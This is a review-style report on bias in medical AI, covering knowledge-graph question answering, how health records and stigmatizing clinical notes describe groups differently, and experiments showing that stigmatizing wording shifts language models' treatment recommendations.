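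One study tested two small systems, with about 350 million parameters each. QAGNN combined a language model with a graph of about 10,000 concepts from the UMLS and a drug database, while BioLinkBERT used only text. Demographic details changed up to 15% of QAGNN's answers, the rate for African American women identified by name, and up to 23% of BioLinkBERT's, the rate for gay women. By comparison, replacing "patient" with "person" changed about 2% of each system's answers.

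The 15% and 23% figures are the highest of many results, and the 2% figure comes from a one-word swap that added no information to the question. Shaier and colleagues chose that swap because random extra words could have medical associations, but the comparison may make the demographic changes look more unusual than they are. Adding White names changed 10.5% of QAGNN's answers, the same share as adding Black names or Asian names, and Hispanic names changed 12.6%, so much of the effect came from adding any name. The results for sexual orientation look more like bias, because describing the patient as homosexual changed almost twice as many answers in both systems as describing them as bisexual or heterosexual.

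Before the changes, both systems answered only about 40% of the four-option questions correctly. Some changes affected accuracy, and adding sex and ethnicity together lowered QAGNN's by up to 6 percentage points.

QAGNN's graph contained no concepts for these groups, so the changes can't have come from a biased link to one of them. The system handles each answer option as follows:

1. It matches words in the question and the option to graph concepts, and collects the concepts on paths of up to two links between them.
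2. A language model turns the full text, including any demographic words, into a vector.
3. The system adds this vector to the collected part of the graph as an extra node.
4. The language model scores how relevant each graph concept is to the text.
5. A graph neural network combines everything into a score for the option.

Adding "Black" to the question should leave the first step unchanged, but it alters the vector in the second step and the relevance scores in the fourth, so the same medical facts receive different weights. Shaier and colleagues suggest that demographic information leaks into the answer because the system uses the text as well as the graph.

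On this account, the bias comes from the language model, although it affects how the system uses the graph. To confirm this, researchers would have to run QAGNN's language model with and without the graph. The gap between 15% and 23% can't confirm it, because the two systems use different language models. Such bias could also enter DR.KNOWS through its graph search, which can start from the patient's sex.

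### Reweighting links to social factors

Shang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Social Determinants of Health into Knowledge Graphs*, added social information to the graph. They took 7,025 MIMIC-III discharge notes already labeled for social support, education, economic situation, living environment, and alcohol, tobacco and drug use. They linked these factors to the diseases and drugs in the same patients' records, and added symptoms and other observable traits from PrimeKG. The resulting graph had 7,909 nodes and about 1.1 million links. They then trained a graph convolutional network on it to predict which drugs go with which diseases.

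In such a graph, a drug that doctors gave to homeless patients has a link to homelessness. The link helps to shape the drug's vector, and so affects its score for every disease. The team wanted the score to be the same whichever value of a social factor the drug was linked to. For a factor with two values, w₀ and w₁, they define bias as:

D = |φ(u, v, with u linked to w₀) − φ(u, v, with u linked to w₁)|

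Here φ is the score for drug u and disease v. To measure D, the team took drugs with no link to either w₀ or w₁ and hid one known disease link for each. They made two copies of the graph, linked the drugs to w₀ in one and to w₁ in the other, and averaged the absolute difference between each hidden link's two scores.

To reduce the gap, they gave the links between drugs and social factors adjustable weights, where previously every link had counted equally. They froze the rest of the network and trained these weights to minimize the average squared difference between the scores in the two copies. This training used a different set of drug–disease links from the final test.

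| Social factor | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 67.95 | 8.83 | 87% |
| Economic situation | 92.40 | 6.91 | 93% |
| Living environment | 158.30 | 20.36 | 87% |
| Social support present | 5.30 | 1.37 | 74% |
| Social support lost | 33.16 | 3.15 | 91% |

The remedy did not measurably reduce accuracy. The team ranked each true drug–disease pair against 20 random ones and calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true pair always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.3606 before the remedy and 0.3607 after.

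The reductions are large, but the gaps are in raw score units with no fixed scale, so it is unclear whether even a gap of 158 would change which drug the system recommends. The test also used artificial links, and its drugs were unusual because they had no existing link to the factor. One was an experimental drug from a placebo-controlled trial.

Setting the new weights to zero would remove nearly all the gap, so the remedy may work mainly by making the system ignore social factors. That would be right for many decisions, but not for all, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to refrigerate insulin. Shang and colleagues did not test race or sex, and they did not feed their predictions to a language model. Their method adjusts only existing links, so it would not help a patient whose disease has too few.

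### Choosing paths cannot add missing links

Gao suggests reducing bias in the graph by selecting paths specific to each case, which can help with links that are present but irrelevant. If a well-studied disease has hundreds of links, a good ranker can ignore those unrelated to the patient, which reduces the disease's advantage. The ranker in the study still chose some irrelevant paths, including ones to scrotal hernia and chronic neutrophilia (a persistently high count of one type of white blood cell) for one patient. For another, it chose a path from "consulting with" to "consultation-action", which gives no clue to the diagnosis.

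Good path selection can't make up for a link missing from the graph. In the invented example, a good ranker might place B's two paths above A's many weaker ones, but it couldn't do so if the graph had no path from the patient's findings to B. Gao's evaluation of the ranker could not reveal this problem, because the answer key included only diagnoses within two links of the patient's findings in the graph.

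The *LogosKG* study, which Gao co-wrote, shows that a graph can remove diagnoses that the language model suggested unaided. In the first round, the model lists possible diagnoses, and the system deletes those that the graph does not connect to the patient's findings within a set number of links. In one case, with a limit of one link, the filter removed two of the model's five suggestions, kidney stones and low blood volume. Neither was in the doctor's diagnosis, but Cheng and colleagues warn that such strict filtering can also remove relevant diagnoses. A disease with few links is more likely to fail the filter, so a patient who has it could be worse off than with no graph.

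In the second round, the system offers the model more candidates from the graph. In the same case there were eleven, and the model chose diabetes. This matched the doctor's diagnosis of newly discovered diabetes with ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), which the model's first list had missed. The graph can therefore correct the model's omissions as well as cause new ones.

Searching further through a knowledge graph reaches more diseases. Most correct diagnoses in the UMLS graph lay within one or two links of the patient's findings, but some in PrimeKG lay four or five links away. When Cheng and colleagues allowed longer paths, scores for GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models generally rose on one of two test sets, a large collection of symptom–diagnosis pairs. But longer paths also add many more candidates to sort through. The team acknowledges that retrieval helps little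 if the graph lacks evidence connecting a symptom with a diagnosis. Their results do not compare diseases that have many links with those that have few.

Gao suggests that future versions could use demographic details to judge which paths are relevant. This might bring up pregnancy-related paths for a pregnant patient, but Shaier and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant details could also change the ranking.

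Another option is to rely less on the graph where it is sparse. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) does this in a prompt for generating artificial doctor-patient conversations. The prompt includes a hidden score from 0 to 1 for how well the graph covers the patient's symptoms. At 0.7 or above, the model should reason mostly from the graph, and at 0.3 or below, mainly from its own medical knowledge. This could limit the harm from a sparse graph. However, the score could be high even when the patient's disease has few links, because the same symptoms may have many links to other diseases.

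### Graphs written by language models

Some developers use a language model to fill in missing links. *GRAPHCARE* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model to list as many relationships as possible for a medical concept. For tuberculosis, the output might include (tuberculosis, may be treated with, antibiotics) and (tuberculosis, affects, lungs). The system repeats the request, merges the triples with part of an existing graph, and groups similar concepts. It then combines the graphs for a patient's conditions, procedures and drugs, and uses the result to predict outcomes such as death or readmission and to recommend drugs.

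Generating triples with a language model fills gaps quickly, but the model learned from much of the same literature that left those gaps. It will probably list more triples for breast cancer than for fallopian tube cancer. Grouping similar concepts could also merge a rare disease into a better-known one. Jiang and colleagues worked with medical professionals to evaluate the triples, which reduces the risk of false ones, but reviewers can spot a false triple much more easily than a missing one.

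Evidence from outside medicine also gives reason for caution. Kraft (2025), in *On Knowledge in AI*, reviewed research on social bias in knowledge graphs and found only 18 publications. The causes of bias included the tools that extract facts from text, the make-up of the contributor group, and contributors' cognitive biases. Kraft also found that adding facts from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited general knowledge graph, did not free language models of bias. In medicine, *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026), which uses a graph to generate follow-up questions for patients, warns that bias in the graph could make the questions less relevant or less safe.

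A model-written graph also makes it harder to tell inherited bias from the model's own. Suppose a language model tends to attribute women's chest pain to anxiety and writes that link into a graph. If the same model later uses the graph, comparing its answers with and without the graph may not reveal the bias, as could happen with GPT-4 and the old kidney equation. Developers would need to record which triples a model wrote, and which model it was.

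## How patient records come to describe groups differently

Many clinical language models work from patients' records, and some knowledge graphs take their links from thousands of them. A record contains what doctors and nurses observed, did and wrote down. It has no entry for an appointment the patient couldn't get to, and often none for a test that nobody ordered. If these gaps are more common in one group, patients from different groups can have different records of the same illness before any model processes them.

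### From an illness to a recorded diagnosis

A diagnosis reaches the record only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders the right test, and someone enters the result. Differences between groups at each step compound, so records can show different rates of kidney disease in two groups even if the disease is equally common in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 20% | 20% |
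| Share of them who see a doctor | 90% | 70% |
| Share of those who then get the test | 80% | 60% |
| Share of those who then get a diagnosis code | 90% | 90% |
| People with the disease in their record | 13.0% | 7.6% |

The records make the disease look 1.7 times as common in group A. A single patient's file can also mislead a model, because a missing diagnosis can mean either that the test was normal or that the patient was never tested.

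Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 116 studies of bias in health records. In one example, lesbian and gay patients at five US health centres were less likely to have had cervical cancer screening than bisexual and heterosexual patients. Records can also contain wrong measurements. Skin colour affects pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, so a Black patient's record may show a normal reading when the true level is low. The reviewers left out 45 papers that showed a difference between groups without evidence of bias, since some diseases are more common in some groups.

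Patients who see doctors more often also have more entries in their records. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are not relevant to stroke, but they are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care.

Codes depend on what clinicians write. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, point out that what clinicians write could vary with a patient's race, although they know of no evidence that ICD-10 coding does. Demographic fields can be wrong too. Registration staff sometimes fill in a patient's race themselves, and the gender field often holds a transgender patient's sex assigned at birth, according to Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient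 Records*. Errors like these make it harder to tell which groups have worse records.

### Past cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of treating care received as a measure of care needed involves a commercial algorithm that was not a language model. US health systems used its scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

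The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health. If a score has the same meaning for both groups, then:

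E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome of interest and E is the average. When Y was cost, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. When Y was the number of active chronic illnesses, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had 4.8 illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

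Both results are possible because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. On average, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2) and more emergency visits, but fewer outpatient visits. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Possible causes include transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

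To simulate a fairer selection, the team then replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the algorithm that predicted cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic illness.

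Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most chronic illness would have given 26.9%.

The count of chronic illnesses also comes from the record, so it misses undiagnosed diseases. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings supported the finding, since Black patients had worse diabetes and higher blood pressure at the same score. A clinical language model could make a similar mistake if it judged the severity of patients' illness by their past referrals and procedures, but this study did not test one.

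### Doubt and blame in the notes

Even when two patients receive the same care, their doctors may describe them differently. Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or demeans the patient, such as "drug seeking" or "noncompliant". It can influence the next doctor who reads the note and can change a language model's recommendation.

Himmelstein and colleagues searched 48,651 admission notes from one academic medical centre for words that professional guidelines and earlier studies advise against. They found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of all notes. For each of the three conditions they examined, they counted only wording specific to that condition.

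| Patients | Notes with stigmatizing language | Black–White gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 0.67 percentage points |
| Diabetes | 6.9% | 2.11 points |
| Substance use disorder | 3.4% | 2.16 points |
| Chronic pain | 0.7% | 1.00 point |

Differences between note authors explained almost none of the variation, so the gap did not come from a few doctors. The data did not include income, so the study can't separate the effects of race and poverty.

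*Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies published by April 2022. The studies defined stigmatizing language differently, using sources such as interviews, expert panels and close reading of notes. Three did not report patients' race. In one study, Sun and colleagues found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their record, such as "agitated" or "not compliant".

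The largest study of doubt about patients' credibility in clinical notes is Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*. It covers 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in one US health system. The team trained a classifier to find wording that questions a patient's honesty ("claims", "insists") or ability to give a reliable account ("poor historian"). The classifier detected such wording in 0.82% of notes, and wording that supports the patient's credibility, such as "good historian", in 0.26%.

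| Compared with notes about White patients | Odds of undermining wording | Odds of supporting wording |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 29% higher | 18% lower |
| Hispanic patients | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Asian patients | 15% lower | 30% higher |

Before adjustment, the odds of undermining wording were 55% higher for Black patients. The adjustments included insurance and recorded diagnoses of substance use disorder and severe mental illness. Adjusting for these diagnoses makes the comparison fairer if they are accurate, but it could hide some bias if doctors give them more readily to Black patients.

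Notes about Hispanic patients differed in two opposite ways that can't be seen in the average. They were less likely to question the patients' honesty but more likely to question their ability to give a reliable account, which may partly reflect language barriers. Beach and colleagues acknowledge that doubt is sometimes justified and that a single phrase doesn't prove bias against a particular patient.

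Much less research covers gender-expansive patients, including transgender and nonbinary people. Xue and colleagues labeled notes from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston dataset that Gao used. They found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of 366 notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of 388 notes about other patients.

Much of the difference came from misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he". When misgendering was excluded, the rate for gender-expansive patients was 41.8%. After adjustment for race, age and language, their odds were still about twice as high, compared with nearly five times as high when misgendering was included.

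The team found these patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the sample over-represents notes that discuss gender identity openly. The team also did not adjust for the reason for admission. If more of the gender-expansive patients came to hospital in a psychiatric crisis, for example, that could explain some of the remaining gap, because words like "agitated" counted as stigmatizing.

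Stigmatizing language in patient records can differ more by housing status or substance use than by race. Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes from New York's public hospital system for nine terms, including "combative" and "hysterical". At least one term appeared in the records of 15.9% of patients who had been homeless and 15.3% of those with an alcohol or drug use disorder, compared with 3.1% of all patients. The rate was 4.7% for White patients, 4.1% for Black patients and 2.1% for Hispanic patients.

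### AI drafts and doctors' edits

Software now drafts many clinical notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the versions clinicians signed. The notes came from outpatient clinics in one California health system that had tried two commercial products.

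The team searched the AI-drafted sections and the clinician-edited versions for 251 terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the edited versions. Clinicians added terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every term from 2,371 others.

Two words, "states" and "apparently", account for about three-quarters of the net increase in the number of terms. "Patient states she has a headache" can suggest doubt, but it can also just report what she said. Beach and colleagues left such hearsay wording out of their study because of this ambiguity. Some of the other additions look less neutral. "Uncontrolled" appeared 577 times in the drafts and 883 times in the final notes, and clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times.

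The study therefore does not support the idea that a clinician's review will remove stigmatizing language from an AI draft. Its evidence that editing makes notes more stigmatizing is weaker, because it depends heavily on two ambiguous words. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare patient groups, so it is unclear whether the edits widen or narrow racial gaps.

### Why estimates range from under 1% to over 60%

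Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend heavily on what researchers count and where they look.

| Study | What counted | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gogia and colleagues | Nine negative terms | All medical notes | 0.6% |
| Beach and colleagues | Doubt about credibility, judged in context | Notes from four specialties | 0.8% |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Lists for diabetes, substance use and pain | Hospital admission notes | 2.5% |
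| Zhou and colleagues | 251 terms, whatever the context | Edited sections of outpatient notes | 24.0% |
| Xue and colleagues | Doubt, noncompliance and negative descriptions, judged by readers | Hospital notes about patients who were not gender-expansive | 25.5% |

A stigmatizing phrase is more likely to appear in a long note than a short one, and more likely to appear somewhere in a patient's record if the patient has many notes. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* reports such wording in about 1 in 10 notes but in the records of nearly 40% of patients.

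Reported rates of stigmatizing language also depend on which patients are studied. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, cite rates of 42.8% to 59.1% for several types of hospital note. Those figures come from Weiner and colleagues' study of patients with substance use disorder, so they don't apply to patients in general.

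Word lists also produce many false hits. In the AI drafts that Zhou and colleagues studied, "control" and "believes" made up 52% of all hits, although "pain control" is ordinary medical language. The list also flagged "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. Himmelstein and colleagues counted 25,899 uses of "failure", which also appears in "heart failure". Their 1,197 flagged notes could hardly contain that many, so the 2.5% figure must leave out most of those uses.

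Human readers reviewed 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV that each contained a suspicious word or phrase and judged 36% of them not stigmatizing in context, which gives a rough idea of how often word matches are wrong. According to the figures in Chen and colleagues, readers confirmed stigmatizing language in 72% of the sentences about Black patients and 64% of those about White patients, so a simple word count on these notes would understate the racial gap.

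Other stigmatizing sentences contain no listed word. A doctor can express scepticism by putting a patient's words in quotation marks, such as by writing that he states his pain is "still a 10". A doctor can also write that a patient "reports adherence to meds but doesn't know Lasix dosing", which casts doubt on the claim without calling it false.

Which words a study counts can even reverse its finding. In Beach and colleagues' study, every group of undermining terms was more common in notes about Black patients except "drug seeking" and "narcotic seeking", which were less common. The team suspects that doctors avoid these terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype.

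Counting only negative wording can also mislead. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that Black patients' notes had higher odds of containing stigmatizing language, but also 19% higher odds of containing wording that respected the patients' preferences or autonomy.

### How one remark spreads through a record

Clinicians often copy text from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured this in 104 million notes from one US health system. They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record.

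By this measure, 50.1% of all text was copied. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Of the copied text, 45.9% came from a different author. Some of these matches may come from shared templates, but the method misses paraphrased text.

Copying keeps important facts visible in a record that few doctors have time to read in full. But it also spreads mistakes, and correcting one note leaves the copies unchanged. Steinkamp and colleagues did not track stigmatizing wording, so their results don't show how often it spreads this way. If one doctor calls a patient a "poor historian" and four colleagues copy the phrase, a language model that retrieves all five notes may treat one doctor's opinion as agreement among five.

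## How the wording of a note changes a model's recommendation

Randomized experiments on medical students and junior doctors suggest that a sceptical phrase in a patient's record can change what the next reader does, and so harm the patient. Later experiments found a similar effect in language models.

### The same patient in two notes

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers at a large urban medical centre gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in severe pain. The medical facts matched, but in about 20 places one note used stigmatizing words or details based on real records from the same centre. The patient arrives "with 10/10 pain" in the neutral note and "stating he has 10/10 pain" in the other. *Beyond Words*, an article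 on teaching medical students about the language of notes, points out that "with" presents the pain as a fact, while "stating" makes it sound subjective and even suspicious.

The residents also chose painkillers and doses. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher scores mean stronger treatment, they averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one. On a 7-to-35 scale of attitudes towards the patient, students and residents together averaged 20.3 after the stigmatizing note and 25.1 after the neutral one. (The researchers corrected these figures in October 2018, and the original abstract gives different ones.) Many readers noticed the tone. Only 45% of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its author felt neutral or positive towards the patient, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral note. The experiment doesn't show whether the readers who noticed the tone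 were less influenced by it.

Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, ran a similar test with 366 students at three Chicago-area medical schools. The patient was in opioid withdrawal, and students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment on average (p = 0.027). The wording had a small effect, explaining about 1.3% of the variation in the students' choices.

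### Nine models and four invented patients

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that stigmatizing language in health records affected the performance of a model that predicts whether patients will die. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested treatment decisions in nine large language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four patients: one with sickle cell disease, one with knee pain and obesity, one with cirrhosis, and one with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm.

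For each note, the team prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements. Seven expressed doubt about what the patient reported, seven blamed the patient by treating missed care as a personal failing, and seven maligned the patient with demeaning or stereotyping language. Most replacements changed only the tone, but some also changed the information, as the table shows.

| Type and patient | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | Information that changes |
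|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt, knee pain | His symptoms "have not improved" | He "claims" that they have not improved | None |
| Blame, knee pain | He "has not started" the aquatic therapy | He "failed to start" it | None |
| Blame, sickle cell | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | How often he takes extra |
| Blame, sickle cell | He had difficulty getting to an appointment after moving home | He "no-showed" | Why he missed it |
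| Maligning, sickle cell | He has 8–10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them | He "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | The number of crises |

Each patient's note had 15 versions: one neutral, nine with 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single type, and five with 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 replacements drawn at random from all three types. The team combined each version with 128 sets of demographic details, such as name, age, gender and race. This made 1,920 queries per model for each condition. All the sickle cell patients were Black, so the team varied their sexual orientation instead of race, by changing the partner mentioned in the note.

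The models chose from four options. For knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, an MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon scored 50, and both together scored 100. The average for a set of answers is therefore:

score = 50 × (share of intermediate choices) + 100 × (share of fullest choices)

Huang and colleagues subtracted each model's score on the neutral notes from its score on the stigmatizing ones. If a model chose both the scan and the referral for every neutral note, but left out the referral for half of the stigmatizing ones, its score would fall from 100 to 75.

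The researchers also asked the models to fill in a ten-item questionnaire, originally designed for health care staff, about their attitude to the patient. Its items include how much the respondent respects the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort.

All nine models recommended less intensive care when notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted their decisions significantly, and the shift grew as the number of such sentences rose to seven. The paper presents the sizes of these effects in charts, and its text mainly gives their order.

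| | Treatment score | Attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of wording with the largest effect | Doubt | Blame |
| Patient most affected | Fibromyalgia | Sickle cell disease |
| Models most affected | Qwen-3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Model least affected | GLM-5.0 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |

The wording of the note changed treatment recommendations most for fibromyalgia, possibly because the model has little to go on except the patient's account, so a note that casts doubt on that account removes most of the evidence. The effect was smallest for sickle cell disease, possibly because those notes closely follow the ones from the 2018 experiment, which the models may have seen in training along with its conclusion.

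Attitude scores fell in every model and condition, even where treatment scores barely changed. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording damages the model's internal picture of the patient. A simpler explanation is that the answers to some of the questions are already in the note. A model that reads "noncompliant" and then rates the patient as likely to ignore medical advice may only be repeating the note, so the treatment scores are better evidence of harm.

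### Wording compared with stated race and sex

Wording had a much larger effect than any demographic detail. The team measured both effects on treatment choice with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The weak effect of demographics fits Young and Matthews's finding that race and sex labels had little effect on how models rated pain. But the comparison favours wording because it sets a few words of demographic detail against as many as 21 rewritten phrases.

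Stigmatizing wording can also create a gap between groups in a model that ignores race and sex entirely, if doctors use it more often for one group. The average gap would be:

gap = (p₁ − p₂) × Δ

Suppose stigmatizing wording in a patient's notes lowers a model's treatment score by 20 points, an invented figure. The average gap between two groups would then be 20 points multiplied by the difference in the shares of their notes or records that contain such wording. Himmelstein and colleagues found a Black–White difference of 0.67 percentage points in admission notes, which would produce an average gap of 0.13 points. In the New York records that Gogia and colleagues searched, 15.9% of patients who had been homeless had at least one stigmatizing term, compared with 3.1% of all patients, which would produce a gap of about 2.6 points. These averages are small because most patients' notes contain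 no such wording. A patient whose notes contain it would still score 20 points lower, so an audit that reports only average differences between racial groups could miss most of the harm.

### Whether tone alone explains the drop

Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain the result. They compared each model with itself, so a model that is cautious with everyone would not look biased. Language models' answers also vary at random, but that would not shift nine models' answers in the same direction, or shift them further with each added phrase.

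The significance tests are less informative than the number of queries suggests, because the study covers only four cases. The 128 demographic versions of each note describe the same illness in nearly the same words. The study is reliable evidence of what happens with those four notes, but much weaker evidence of how often it would happen across a hospital's patients.

The study also lacks a control for rewording itself, and some kinds of rewording affect models' answers more than others. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), models given identical retrieved evidence answered differently depending on how a patient's question was framed, but switching between technical and plain language had no observable effect. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes such a control in its study of edited notes, by having a model reword the passage while keeping every finding and how certain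 it is. Adding this control to Huang and colleagues' experiment would show how much of the drop comes from stigma and how much from any change of words.

Some of the replacements also change facts, which is a harder problem. Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, but "frequently overuses" describes a different pattern from "sometimes requires more", and a doctor could reasonably respond to it differently. In the cirrhosis case, the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months according to the neutral note, but he "claims" this in the stigmatizing one. Abstinence can matter for a liver transplant referral, so real uncertainty about it would be relevant. Rerunning the test with only the replacements that leave the facts alone would show how much the factual changes affect the model's recommendations.

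The neutral notes usually report missed treatment too, which partly answers another objection, that a doctor needs to know about it. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the patient could not take his diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The stigmatizing version calls him "intermittently noncompliant" and puts his "trouble" getting there in quotation marks. A doctor reading either version would have the same reason to act on the missed doses.

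The scores cover only four fixed options. A doctor who learned of the pharmacy problem might arrange a delivery, but none of the options includes that. The gap might be larger or smaller if the model wrote its own recommendation.

A higher score does not always mean better care, either. For sickle cell disease, the largest dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, gets the top score, although the note later describes the patient as sleepy and unable to tolerate his oxygen mask. A smaller dose might be safer, but then it would also be safer for the patient in the neutral note. If the notes differ only in tone, a model that treats the two patients differently is making a mistake with one of them.

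Evidence from real patients is mixed on whether less care does harm. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) compares hospital patients just above and just below the obesity cut-off, whose health is about the same. Those just above it receive less diagnostic effort and are more likely to die in hospital. The providers who account for this result also use more stigmatizing language about those patients, but the language may reflect their attitudes rather than cause the deaths.

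*Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* found no significant link between stigmatizing language and readmission, cost, leaving against medical advice or starting medication for addiction. It covered only 221 hospital stays, at a centre with a strong addiction service, and most of the stigmatizing language was the relatively mild "abuse", as in "substance abuse".

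### Longer reasoning and rewriting the note

In the main runs, Huang and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum. They then tried two remedies, using the most affected model for each condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and LLaMA for fibromyalgia.

The first remedy was to set reasoning to high or maximum, so that the model worked through the case before choosing. This reduced the drop in treatment scores but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. With Gemini and the cirrhosis case, the benefit almost disappeared when the number of phrases was highest. The main results therefore probably overstate the effect in models that reason at length, but reasoning does not reliably prevent it.

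The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then base its recommendation on the rewritten note. This worked less well than longer reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models are poor at recognizing stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Their rewriting prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning but gave no examples. A better prompt might work better, since George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) reports that prompting and other settings strongly affect how well models identify such language.

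But even a perfect rewrite could not have recovered the neutral note. The prompt required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. A model can change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it can't restore the explanation that the patient had difficulty getting there. It also has no basis for changing "frequently overuses" to "sometimes requires more". Part of the failure may come from information missing from the stigmatizing notes, which no rewriting prompt can recover without another source, such as the patient.

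### Patients' tone and AI-written summaries

Models also receive patients' own words, through messages and chatbots. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 800 texts to test how changes of gender, style and format affected the decisions of four models and 36 medical students. For the style changes, a language model added either hesitant words ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ones ("wow", "really") to messages and case summaries. The students and models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

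The team concluded that gender and style affected models more than people. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the changed ones:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original text and b is the answer to the changed text. Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when a respondent nearly always gives the same answer, as the models did. A model that recommends tests for 98% of patients and never changes an answer would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends tests for half of the patients and changes one answer in five, equally in both directions, would score 0.28 bits and so look more stable than the model.

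Other figures in the study suggest that style affected the students a great deal. On the cancer cases, most of the models almost never recommended managing at home. On this question, the majority answers of students and models matched for 38% of the original texts and 94% of the colourful ones, so mainly the students must have changed their answers, recommending home care less often for the colourful texts. Words like "really" and "very" can make symptoms sound worse, so the rewording changed more than style.

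For the format changes, GPT-4 turned written cases into doctor–patient conversations and then summarized the patient's replies. The summaries contained only what the simulated patient had said, so they may have left out clinically important details. When the students read the summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and allocated about 20% fewer tests and referrals. The models' overall recommendations changed little. A hospital that checks its AI summaries by testing whether another model reaches the same decision could therefore miss an effect on its doctors.

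*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a later and better test of tone. It compares five models with the majority decision of a panel of ten qualified physicians on the original text. GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on that text, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost 10.1 percentage points when the patient's tone became colourful. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost at most 3.6 points under any change of gender or tone.

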